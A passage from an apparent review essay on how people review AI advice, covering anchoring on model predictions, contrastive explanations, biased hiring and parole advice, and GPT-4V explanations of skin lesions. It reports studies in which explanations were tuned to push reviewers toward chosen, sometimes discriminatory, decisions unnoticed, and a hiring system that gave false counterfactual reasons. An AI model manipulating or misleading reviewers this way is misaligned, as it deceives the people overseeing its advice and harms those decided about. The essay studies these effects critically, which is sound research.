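Another problem with these weights is that experts would change some of their estimates on a second look even without a model. In an invented example, the true figure is 30%, the model predicts 32%, and an expert's first estimate is 50%. Two weeks later she looks again, without seeing the prediction, and says 38%. Her calculated reliance on the prediction would be 12 / (6 + 12), or 0.67, even though she never saw it. Her second estimate is closer to the model's because both are closer to the true figure than her first was.

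The same thing happens in the regression. If an expert's errors on the two occasions were unrelated and the model was about as accurate as she was, the regression would give similar weights to her first estimate and the prediction even if she never saw the prediction. People tend to repeat their mistakes on the same image, so the effect is probably smaller, but the study provides no way to measure how much smaller. The effect could also explain part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30, because an expert whose first estimate was worse than the model's would tend to move closer to the model on a fresh look anyway.

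A control group that worked alone both times, like the one in the estate agents' experiment, would have solved the problem. The aided round also always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement in accuracy.

### Hurry and experience

Under the countdown, the weight on the model's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), which fits the idea that people adjust less when they have less time to think. An experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on predicting students' performance found the same, but Rosbach and colleagues review other studies in which time pressure had no effect on anchoring or made people rely less on automation. Unaided estimates were also less accurate under the countdown, which would reduce their weight in the regression whatever the experts thought of the model.

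Relying more on an AI prediction under time pressure may also be reasonable. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, describes an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be the best strategy once the time and effort of thinking are taken into account. A pathologist with ten seconds for an image can't check many marked cells, so the prediction may be the best information she has.

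The countdown did not make wrong predictions overturn correct judgements more often. The errors in these cases were larger with the countdown, at 27.79 points compared with 19.42, but chance could easily produce such a difference because each condition had 19 cases and the errors varied widely.

Rosbach and colleagues grouped the experts into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up in experience. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. They also caution that experienced experts may have ignored good advice as well as bad. Among the intensive-care doctors, experience was almost unrelated to following the system. The only hint of a relationship was for the vasopressor, where more experienced doctors stayed slightly closer to the suggested dose.

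Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the model, while those who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. In the second case, reliance may have raised confidence rather than the reverse, because experts may feel more confident in an estimate that is close to the model's.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared a case-specific explanation with a feature list on a measure of anchoring. The kitchen study compared a set of several explanations with none, the intensive-care study compared a feature list with none, and the pathology study had only one kind of aided screen. Haag and colleagues came closest, because one group saw feature attributions and another saw an evaluation of the price used as the anchor, but that evaluation included no reasons.

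A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison either. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tests examples, SHAP values and if-then rules as explanations, along with predictions that have no explanation. This allows a comparison of a feature list with examples, but the study is about users' decisions in general, and a difference in decisions would not show that one explanation had weakened an anchor.

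An experiment on the ward could show doctors the same patient with a score of either 43% or 23%, and with either a feature list or the explanation that points to Wednesday's creatinine result. That result would be back to normal for some patients and still high for others. If the explanation works, the score should have less influence when the new result contradicts the earlier reading behind the score, and about the same influence when it confirms that reading. If the score lost influence in both cases, the explanation would only have made doctors warier of it.

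## Explaining the difference from the reviewer's likely answer

A contrastive explanation helps a reviewer only if it addresses the answer she had in mind, which the system usually doesn't know. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to predict that answer. They compared one-sided explanations, which only support the system's choice, with contrastive ones, which explain how that choice differs from the one a person would probably make. People who saw the contrastive explanations made better decisions on their own afterwards, but they followed wrong advice just as often.

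Buçinca and colleagues were mainly concerned with people's decision-making skill. An earlier study by Gajos and Mamykina found that recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even when the explanations contained facts they could have learned. Buçinca's team suspected that such explanations often fail to address what the reader doesn't know.

### Predicting the likely choice

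Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The options were aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming. One such person, Natalie, is 62, retired and gets little exercise. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys group and indoor activities. The task resembles choosing a treatment, since a clinician also has to weigh goals, limits and preferences, but it requires no medical training.

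The software rates how well each exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. It has two sets of weights. One comes from an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, who ranked exercises for 12 invented people. The other comes from 20 members of the public, who each chose one exercise out of seven for each of five people. Each choice implies that the exercise was preferred to the other six, so the 100 choices gave 600 comparisons. A linear classifier then found the weights that best reproduced each set of comparisons.

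The expert's weights determine the correct answer, and the public's weights predict what people would choose. The foil is the exercise, other than the one the system suggests, that scores highest on the public's weights. In a test on 50 new people, the two sets of weights produced the same top exercise 60% of the time. In those cases the foil was the public's predicted second choice, so it is the most likely mistake rather than the most likely answer.

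### From two choices to an explanation

To find the contrast, the software subtracts the foil's weighted ratings from those of the suggested exercise, using the expert's weights. With invented figures, the calculation for Natalie could look like this:

| | Pilates (suggestion) | Resistance training (foil) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Building muscle | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
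| Flexibility | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Preferences | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.3 | +0.4 |

Intensity and preferences are excluded because the two exercises are equal on them. A language model, GPT-4, then writes the explanation from Natalie's description, the two exercises and the names of the dimensions on which each is better. It adds connecting facts, such as how pilates improves flexibility.

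The participant first reads that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and then that the AI suggests pilates. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The one-sided version recommends pilates because its intensity suits her fitness, it serves both of her goals, and she can do it indoors in a group. Both versions relate their reasons to Natalie, so the experiment tests the value of the contrast, not of tying an explanation to the case.

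### Better decisions afterwards

Participants made five decisions alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. Buçinca and colleagues measured independent skill by the share of correct answers in the last five, adjusted for the first five. They simulated the system so that it was right in ten of the 14 assisted decisions. Of 800 US adults recruited through Prolific, they kept 628, in five groups:

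- No help.
- A suggestion with a one-sided explanation.
- A suggestion contrasted with the predicted choice.
- A suggestion contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise, which the screen also presented as many people's choice.
- A suggestion contrasted with the participant's own answer, which they gave first. If they had already chosen the suggested exercise, they saw a one-sided explanation.

The table gives the difference from the group without help as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

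| Group | Correct alone afterwards | Difference from no help (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 32% | | |
| One-sided | 39% | 0.30 (0.03 to 0.57) | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted choice | 47% | 0.65 (0.37 to 0.94) | 58% |
| Contrast with random choice | 41% | 0.40 (0.13 to 0.67) | 54% |
| Contrast with own answer | 43% | 0.47 (0.19 to 0.74) | 59% |

Test scores were 8 percentage points higher with the predicted contrast than with the one-sided explanation, a difference of less than half a question on the five-question test (d = 0.35, interval 0.11 to 0.60, p = 0.02 after correction for multiple comparisons). Participants took the test straight after the assisted decisions, so it is unknown whether the gain lasts.

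The comparisons with the group that had no help are less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people in the assisted groups who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but they describe no such rule for the group without help. This would make the assisted groups look better. It shouldn't favour one kind of explanation over another unless the explanations affected who was excluded.

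During the assisted decisions, participants were right 56% of the time with the predicted contrast and 58% with the one-sided explanation. The difference was not significant (d = −0.15, interval −0.39 to 0.10), but the interval includes a loss of roughly 5 percentage points. The claim that the learning did not reduce accuracy is therefore plausible but unproven. Either group would have scored 71% by accepting every suggestion.

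Participants' sense of competence did not correlate with how much they learned. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) found a similar gap in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, in which 85 participants studied with different versions of a language-model tutor. With the standard version, they felt they understood the material well but learned the least. One version used contrasts, but the largest gains came from a version that gave guided hints.

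### Would a contrast reduce confirmation bias?

Nickerson describes a form of confirmation bias in which people forget to ask how well an observation fits the alternative. Natalie's liking for indoor activities fits pilates and resistance training equally well, so it is no reason to prefer either. The one-sided explanation includes it anyway. An explanation that contrasts the two answers includes only the reasons that distinguish them.

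A contrast is also harder to ignore. The confident estate agent could accept the model's price and keep her belief about Green voters because the feature list did not show that this belief was the point in dispute. An explanation that began with her likely answer would have shown this.

The experiment doesn't establish that contrasts work this way. To detect confirmation bias, researchers would have to know what participants believed and how they treated evidence against those beliefs. Only the group that answered first stated a view before seeing the advice. Many of the others may not have had a firm view, since people without help chose correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. New facts about pilates could raise their scores without overcoming any resistance to contrary evidence.

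The differences between the contrasts also leave it unclear whether contrastive explanations help by addressing the reader's own belief. If they do, a contrast with her actual answer should work best and a contrast with a random exercise should do little. But the contrast with participants' own answers did not significantly outperform the one-sided explanation (d = 0.16), and the advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was uncertain (d = 0.26, p = 0.09).

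Both results have possible explanations. A random exercise from this list still suits most people in some respect, and participants who agreed with the system got no contrast. But the benefit could also have come from a shorter text, or from having any second option to think about. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test using the system's own second choice as the foil, which is the simplest alternative. In their simulations, that second choice matched the predicted human choice 63% of the time.

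The participants also filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own views. With the predicted contrast, high scorers got 52% right afterwards and low scorers got 42%. With the one-sided explanation, the figures were 40% and 38%. Each subgroup had only about 60 or 70 people, but if the pattern is real, contrasts give the least help to the people who are probably most prone to confirmation bias.

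### When the prediction about the reviewer is wrong

Given two exercises, the model of human choices picked the one participants preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Prediction was difficult partly because participants disagreed. For some of the invented people, most participants chose the same exercise, but for others their choices varied widely, so no single prediction could have matched everyone's choice.

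Someone who wanted swimming for Natalie doesn't learn what is wrong with swimming from a comparison of pilates and resistance training. The comparison may even lead her to make a new mistake. When participants rejected the system's suggestion, they chose the foil more often if they had seen it on the screen. This happened at similar rates with predicted and random foils. A doctor who rightly put a patient's risk at 60% might likewise lower her estimate after reading that most doctors would put it below 30%.

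Asking for the reviewer's answer first avoids the problem, but participants who had to answer first felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than those who saw the predicted contrast. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the foil could also come from professional guidelines, where these exist, or from a model of the individual reviewer's past choices.

In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) go further and infer a person's misconceptions from their behaviour. In their user study, the system's suggestions corrected 90% of students' misconceptions. However, the system needs a structured description of the knowledge behind the task, which would probably be hard to write for a hospital ward.

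A better model of the reviewer also makes it easier to manipulate her. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained models to predict how people respond to a recommendation and its feature list. The models were right 65% to 79% of the time across four tasks, including one where people judged whether a defendant would reoffend. Li and Yin then adjusted the feature lists to push people towards chosen decisions, while ensuring that each list still supported the system's recommendation. People did better in most tasks when the lists were adjusted to encourage correct decisions, but their decisions became less fair when the lists were adjusted to encourage discriminatory ones. Participants generally didn't notice anything odd about the explanations.

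### When the system is wrong

In the four assisted decisions where the system was wrong, it suggested a mistake that people were likely to make anyway, and the predicted foil was another wrong exercise. The wrong advice roughly halved accuracy. Participants with any kind of AI help got 14% of these decisions right, compared with 29% for those without help.

Together with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that the assisted participants accepted about 73% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice. They were only about 1.6 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, which is far too little for them to be more accurate than a system that is right in 10 of 14 cases.

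Earlier research suggested that seeing a second option makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues think this didn't happen here because the second option, the foil, was usually even worse. A correct foil could warn people, but it could also do harm, because the explanation would argue against the right answer. This never happened with predicted foils, but it could happen with random foils and for participants who answered first.

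The table for Natalie provides an example. Suppose she should do pilates and the participant has chosen it, but the system suggests resistance training. The explanation would say that pilates is better for flexibility but resistance training builds more muscle. Both statements are true, but the participant can't see that pilates gains more on flexibility (0.9) than it loses on muscle (0.5), because the language model receives the names of the dimensions without the size of the differences. Its instructions also restrict the main points to the advantages of the system's choice.

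In earlier studies, making people decide first reduced their reliance on wrong advice. It did not do so here, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that evidence against a participant's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit. The published rate of 59% doesn't separate people who gave up a correct answer from people who replaced one wrong answer with another, so it is unclear how often the contrast made an answer worse.

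Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrasts only when the system is confident. That wouldn't protect the doctor whose patient has an outdated creatinine reading, because the model can be confident about old data. The system could also give the case for both answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's mistakes when they saw evidence for and against each claim.

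### Who prefers a contrast?

A survey of preferences gives less support to contrastive explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and co-authors, 2025) reports a 2022 survey that asked 698 US adults to imagine an AI system had made a decision about them. Each participant read one of six scenarios and ranked six explanations. One explanation listed all the causes. Three contrasted the participant's situation with that of someone who had the opposite outcome, with their own earlier situation or with a hypothetical one. Two described similar cases.

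The complete list came first overall for understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. Participants found it harder to pick out the important information in it, but still felt that it helped their understanding most.

Contrasts did well in three scenarios. After a refused loan, participants most liked the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. For a high risk of a heart condition, a comparison with a low-risk person did about as well as the complete list. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the usual journey also did about as well as the complete list. All three outcomes were unwelcome and had something at stake, which is when people have most reason to ask why they didn't get the better outcome. No contrast stood out for a reassuring medical result or for film recommendations. In their discussion, Ahn and Alikhani describe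 contrasts as less effective in urgent and win-or-lose situations, which is hard to reconcile with the first three results.

Preferences also varied between people. Participants with more education found the complete list easier to understand. In written comments, 14 people objected to comparisons with others and 13 to comparisons of any kind, while 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves.

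None of this contradicts the gain in skill. The survey measured what people liked when they were the subject of a decision, not how well they reviewed one. Its contrasts were also between different people or circumstances, whereas the exercise experiment compared two answers for the same person.

However, the comments raise a problem with letting reviewers choose their own explanations. In 135 of them, people judged an explanation by whether it mentioned factors they considered important or unnecessary, such as income for a loan. This was less common for medical results, which require more specialist knowledge. Ahn and Alikhani recommend letting users choose between simple and detailed explanations, but warn that people may favour explanations that reinforce mistaken beliefs. A reviewer with that tendency could switch off the contrast that challenges her judgement.

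## Hiring and parole decisions with explained advice

A contrastive explanation supports the system's answer, so it can do harm when that answer comes from a discriminatory rule. Advice is biased against a group if the same person would have got a better recommendation as a member of another group. This is a fault in the system, but the reviewer may also be prejudiced, or may make errors unrelated to the group, such as accepting advice unchecked (automation bias). A reviewer with no prejudice against women can still turn them down by following biased advice, and a prejudiced reviewer can reject fair advice.

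Two experiments study these faults separately. In a hiring experiment, the researchers biased the advice and looked for the same bias in people's later choices. In a parole experiment, the advice treated all groups alike, and the researchers measured how unequally participants treated those groups.

### Sixty hiring decisions

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked people from Prolific to act as hiring managers. Each participant chose between pairs of candidates 60 times, first 20 times alone, then 20 times with a system's recommendation, then 20 times alone again. Each candidate had scores from 2 to 10 for experience, references, soft skills and education, and a photograph, which was the only sign of their gender. In each phase, 14 of the 20 pairs were a man and a woman.

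A simple rule recommended the woman in every mixed-gender pair to two of the four groups of participants, and the man to the other two. When both candidates had the same gender, it recommended the one with the higher total score. One group in each condition saw only the recommendation. The other also saw a counterfactual explanation, according to which a higher score on a specific measure where the rejected candidate was weaker would have changed the result.

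That claim was false for every mixed pair, as an invented example shows.

| | Experience | References | Soft skills | Education | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 29 |

A system that favours men recommends Ben and explains that it would have chosen Anna if her education score had been higher. But it would have rejected her even with a score of 10. If her photograph had shown a man, the system would have applied its rule for same-gender pairs and chosen her based on her total score.

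A system recommends Ben over Anna and gives education as the reason. One reviewer notices that Anna is ahead on three of the four scores and wonders why education was decisive. In the next pair, the system prefers a man with the lower education score and gives experience as the reason. She starts counting how often it chooses men, and after a few more pairs she suspects that it favors them. Another reviewer has always thought that education matters most in this job, so he finds the reason for choosing Ben sensible and doesn't look at the other scores.

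### Changing the gender instead of the score

A counterfactual that could reveal gender bias would change Anna's gender and rerun the system. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that estimates how many points an applicant's protected attributes added or removed, and flags the decisions they changed. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) argues that counterfactuals in general could reveal discrimination if gender, or words associated with women, kept appearing in them.

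The second kind of clue is easier to miss. Suppose another system doesn't record gender but marks down graduates of women's colleges. It could truthfully explain that it would have recommended Anna if she had gone to a mixed college. The first reviewer sees that the rule works against women, while the second assumes that the college has weak courses. Correcting for protected attributes doesn't fully solve this problem either. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, such a correction narrowed the gap between groups but didn't close it, because the remaining qualifications still correlated with the protected attributes. The paper leaves the question of whether the explanations change reviewers' decisions to future work.

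Professionals may also question counterfactuals themselves. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) is a study of US state court judges who saw counterfactual explanations of pretrial risk scores, and its title expresses the objection. A judge who takes that view might also dismiss "if the defendant had been white", although that statement is meant to test the system.

### During the advice and afterwards

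Of the 363 people who completed the hiring experiment, Kuhl and Bush kept 294 after quality checks. When the two candidates had equal total scores, participants followed the system's recommendation about 70% of the time. The system favoured women for about half of the participants and men for the rest, so people who ignored it would have agreed with it about 50% of the time on average. The four group averages ranged from 63% to 75%, and the explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.123).

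Only eight of the 294 participants reported any systematic bias, even though the recommendations favoured the same gender in every mixed pair. Another 51 guessed at other patterns, such as a heavy weight on education or a preference for the candidate on the left. Any explanation tied to a single case has this weakness, because the evidence of discrimination was in the pattern across the 14 pairs. A running count of the men and women recommended would have shown it.

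After the advice ended, participants' own choices moved as follows, compared with their choices at the start.

| System's bias | Recommendation only | Recommendation and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured women | Towards women | Towards men |
| Favoured men | Towards men | Towards women |

Participants who had seen no explanations moved in the direction of the system's bias, and those who had seen explanations moved the other way. The statistical test (p = 0.003) shows that the explanations changed how participants responded to the direction of the bias. It doesn't establish that any one of the four groups moved away from its own starting point, so the evidence that explanations reversed the bias's effect is weaker than the evidence that they changed it.

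The test also used little data. Kuhl and Bush counted only pairs with equal total scores, since a preference in other pairs could reflect the candidates' qualifications. Only 130 participants saw such a pair both before and after the advice. A rough calculation from the published spread of the scores suggests that these people saw only one or two such pairs in each phase, so each person's measured bias depends on very few choices.

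Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked reactance, a tendency to push back against pressure, perhaps because participants sensed the bias but could not put it into words. The explanations may instead have drawn attention to the rejected candidate, since they were all about that person. The experiment can't distinguish between these accounts. In either case, a manager who starts to favour women after working with a system that favoured men is also biased.

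By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that explanations of a biased model led people to make more unfair decisions, and that this continued after the model and its explanations were removed.

### Seeing unfairness and acting on it

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when an explanation reveals the rule, which the hiring explanations had concealed. In the study, 350 people from Prolific judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers trained a model on altered data in which women repaid less often. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, and others saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. The explanation listed the model's inputs with a bar for each.

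When gender was on the list, participants who saw explanations rated the model as less fair than those who saw none. The explanations made no significant difference to these ratings when university was on the list. In both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who didn't. Those who could see that the model used gender therefore recognised the problem but still followed the model more closely. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the predictions.

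The explanations also raised accuracy, but this is weak evidence in their favour. The researchers estimated the correct answers from data they had constructed so that women repaid less often, which rewarded participants for adopting the model's bias.

After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US anti-discrimination rules use as a warning sign. Participants with explanations then approved more women. Without explanations, the warning did not significantly change the ratio of approval rates, even when participants also learned which colleges women attended. The feature list seems to have helped once people knew what to look for. The equivalent on the hiring task would be to tell managers that the system had chosen a man in every mixed pair, and then show them the reason for its next choice.

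### Parole decisions with a fairness chart

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, put such a warning next to the recommendation. Their participants were 48 laypeople from the United States, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each read profiles of convicted people and decided whether to grant parole. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a "fairness explanation". The order of the three conditions varied between participants.

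The profiles came from arrest records in Broward County, Florida, which included whether each person later reoffended. Daish and colleagues assigned each criminal history to profiles of both sexes and both ethnic groups, so no group had a worse record than another. For every combination of sex, ethnicity and later reoffending, the system recommended parole as often as it recommended denial. It was therefore unbiased but correct only half the time.

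The fairness explanation was a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. A red line marked the size and direction of the overall bias, bars showed how much each input contributed to it, and a pop-up note described the consequences. The measure of bias was a difference in precision:

bias = share of denials that were correct in the majority group − the same share in the minority group

Suppose that, among the people the system would keep in prison, 70 of every 100 white people go on to reoffend but only 50 of every 100 Black people do. The bias is then 20 percentage points, and the system's recommendations to deny parole are wrong more often for Black candidates. The chart shows the system's record but not the reason for its recommendation about the person in the profile.

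Daish and colleagues generated the experiment's charts at random, half with high bias and half with low bias, and paired them with the balanced recommendations, so the charts didn't describe the system's record either. Participants who resisted advice because its chart showed high bias were correcting for a bias the advice didn't have.

### Eight, sixteen and thirty-two decisions

To measure fairness, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap in how each participant treated two groups, ignoring its direction. They did this for sex and ethnicity on five measures, including accuracy, the share denied parole, and the rates of wrongly denying and wrongly granting it. All ten gaps shrank from each condition to the next, and seven of these changes were significant after correction for multiple tests. The table shows four of the gaps, in percentage points.

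| Average gap between groups | Alone (8 decisions) | Recommendation (16) | Recommendation and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by ethnicity | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share denied parole, by ethnicity | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Share denied parole, by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that fairness explanations significantly reduce bias compared with deciding alone. They describe the improvement over unexplained advice as marginal in their abstract but significant in their conclusion.

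A simpler explanation is the number of decisions. With eight decisions, a participant judges four Black and four white candidates. If she is right about three of one group and two of the other, a single case creates a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, one case changes the gap by about 6 points. Because the measure ignores which group the gap favors, these chance differences can't cancel out across participants. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves that several common measures of disparity between groups are too high on average for this reason, especially when the groups are small.

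Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Someone with that accuracy who treated both groups alike would still, by chance, have an average accuracy gap between the groups of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The observed gaps are no larger than these, so the results are what one would expect if neither the advice nor the charts affected fairness.

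Daish and colleagues were aware of the risk and ran a simulation before the study. It showed no significant difference from the unequal numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. They ignored the direction of the gaps because a participant who was harsher on Black candidates would otherwise cancel out one who was harsher on white candidates. That concern is reasonable, but they could have addressed it by comparing eight randomly chosen decisions from each condition. The gaps between men and women also shrank by about as much as the ethnic gaps, although the charts concerned only ethnicity, and a larger number of decisions would reduce both.

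Participants' decisions to deny parole also appeared to improve, with the average share that were correct rising from 45.3% when they decided alone to 53.5% with recommendations and 62.8% with the charts. However, 45.3% is suspiciously low. Half the candidates in each condition had reoffended, so anyone who is right 60% of the time and denies parole to somebody must be right in more than half of those denials. If the researchers scored participants with no denials in a group as 0%, this would lower the average most in the shortest condition.

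### Agreement with the advice

Participants agreed with 58.85% of the recommendations without fairness explanations and 56.61% of those with them. The difference was not significant (t(47) = 1.038, p = 0.305), so the experiment did not show that the explanations reduced automation bias. The 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement ranges from an increase of about 2 percentage points to a decrease of nearly 7, so a modest effect is still possible.

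Agreement here covers both right and wrong advice, but the two can be separated using the published accuracy figures. Acceptance of right advice fell from about 68% to 66%, and of wrong advice from about 49% to 47%. If the charts did anything, they made participants slightly warier of all advice. Nothing on the screen could have helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because the charts were random.

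Daish and colleagues argue that participants understood the charts and deliberately moderated the system's bias. But participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, so they often misread the charts. Comparing how often participants agreed with the advice under high-bias and low-bias charts would test the argument better. Participants who used the charts should have followed the advice less often when the chart showed a high bias, but the published comparison combines the two kinds of chart. Participants also found the charts a burden, rating their usability at 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the recommendations alone.

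## Explanations written by language models for doctors and analysts

A language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to follow than the fairness chart in the parole experiment. It can also refer to the case, use the profession's terms and respond to the reviewer's answer, so it can provide most of what makes an explanation context-relatable.

A language model can relate any conclusion to the details of a case. Suppose a hospital's software gives the model a patient's readmission score of 43% and asks for an explanation. The model could write that the patient's raised creatinine suggests failing kidneys, which make another admission likely for someone with his history. If the score had been 20%, it could have written from the same chart that his kidneys were probably recovering and that he had been stable for months before this admission. Both explanations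 would fit the patient. If the explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong scores, they give the doctor no reason to believe the score.

### Four ways to explain a mole

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with two older kinds in two experiments on skin disease. The first asked 623 members of the public whether moles were harmless or were melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the help of an image classifier. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two, close to its normal accuracy.

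All four groups saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence, and the first saw nothing else. The second also saw a heat map of the regions that contributed to the prediction. The third also saw similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, and the fourth also read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

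| Help | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, these changes also show how far people moved towards the classifier's answer. The written explanation moved them 4.8 points further towards right advice than the bare prediction did, and 6.5 points further towards wrong advice. It made the classifier more persuasive but did not help people notice its mistakes.

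Accuracy still rose most with the written explanation because the classifier was usually right. If people responded the same way to other classifiers, the written explanation would raise accuracy more than the prediction alone whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time.

The differences between the explanations are less certain than they appear. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, Xu and colleagues estimate that when the classifier was wrong, the text lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more than the bare prediction did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.3. They found no significant difference in final accuracy among the four kinds of help.

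In one of the misleading cases, the classifier predicted melanoma for a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer. GPT-4V explained that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This explanation describes the mole in the photograph and uses a criterion that dermatologists also use. Anyone could check it against the picture, but a layperson doesn't know how uneven a mole has to be before it matters. The explanation is context-relatable by the working definition, and explanations of this kind misled people more than a prediction alone did.

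According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V's text rarely described signs that were not there. More often, it applied ambiguous criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present. GPT-4V produced reasons for a prediction the classifier had already made, so its text did not show how the classifier had reached that prediction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

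They suggest showing the public similar photographs instead, because these encourage active comparison. Their results give this little support, since wrong predictions reduced accuracy slightly more among people who saw similar photographs than among people who saw only the prediction. This may be because, when the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, participants saw only melanomas that resembled it, even though some harmless moles might have resembled it more.

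### Poor explanations that still persuade

In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The finding in the paper by Xu and colleagues is narrower. Three dermatologists scored all the explanations for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers classed an explanation as low quality if its average on either score was below 3 out of 5.

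When the classifier was right, written explanations helped more than the other kinds. Their lead was clearest among low-quality explanations, at 11.7 points over heat maps and 9.2 points over similar photographs. Poor written explanations therefore lost less of their influence than poor heat maps did, but this doesn't mean that they convinced people more than good written explanations. The dermatologists agreed only moderately in their scores, so the division between good and poor explanations is imprecise.

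Xu and colleagues suggest that people accept prose more easily because it connects what they see to a conclusion, while a heat map leaves them to work out the connection. When the classifier was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy. It may therefore be hard to convince a patient who has read such an explanation that the diagnosis is wrong.

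### Doctors with little accuracy to lose

The task was harder in the second experiment, where 153 primary-care doctors typed their three most likely diagnoses, in order, for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, and the classifier raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7 points). Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, but chance could easily account for the difference (p = 0.268).

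When the classifier was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu says in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, but that for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

This is plausible, but the doctors' accuracy is a poor test of it. Wrong advice can lower a doctor's score only where she would otherwise have been right, which happened with about one photograph in nine. If she replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong one, she has followed bad advice, but her score stays the same. Counting how often doctors adopted the classifier's wrong diagnoses would be a better test.

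The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the classifier more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is better evidence that experience protects people, although one of the measures has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only where the classifier was correct. But someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly would get two photographs both wrong 78% of the time without any advice. The measure therefore counts lack of skill as deference, which could also explain much of why deferential doctors had been less accurate before they received help.

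Written explanations did have one advantage for the doctors. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without any help. The relationship also persisted when the classifier was wrong, while the other kinds of help weakened it. A doctor who is less sure of her wrong answers is more likely to order a test or ask a colleague before acting on them.

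### Before or after the first answer

In both experiments, participants in half of the conditions answered before seeing the classifier's output, and the rest saw the output first. Those who saw it first later reconsidered their answer with the output hidden. The order made little difference to final accuracy for either the public or the doctors.

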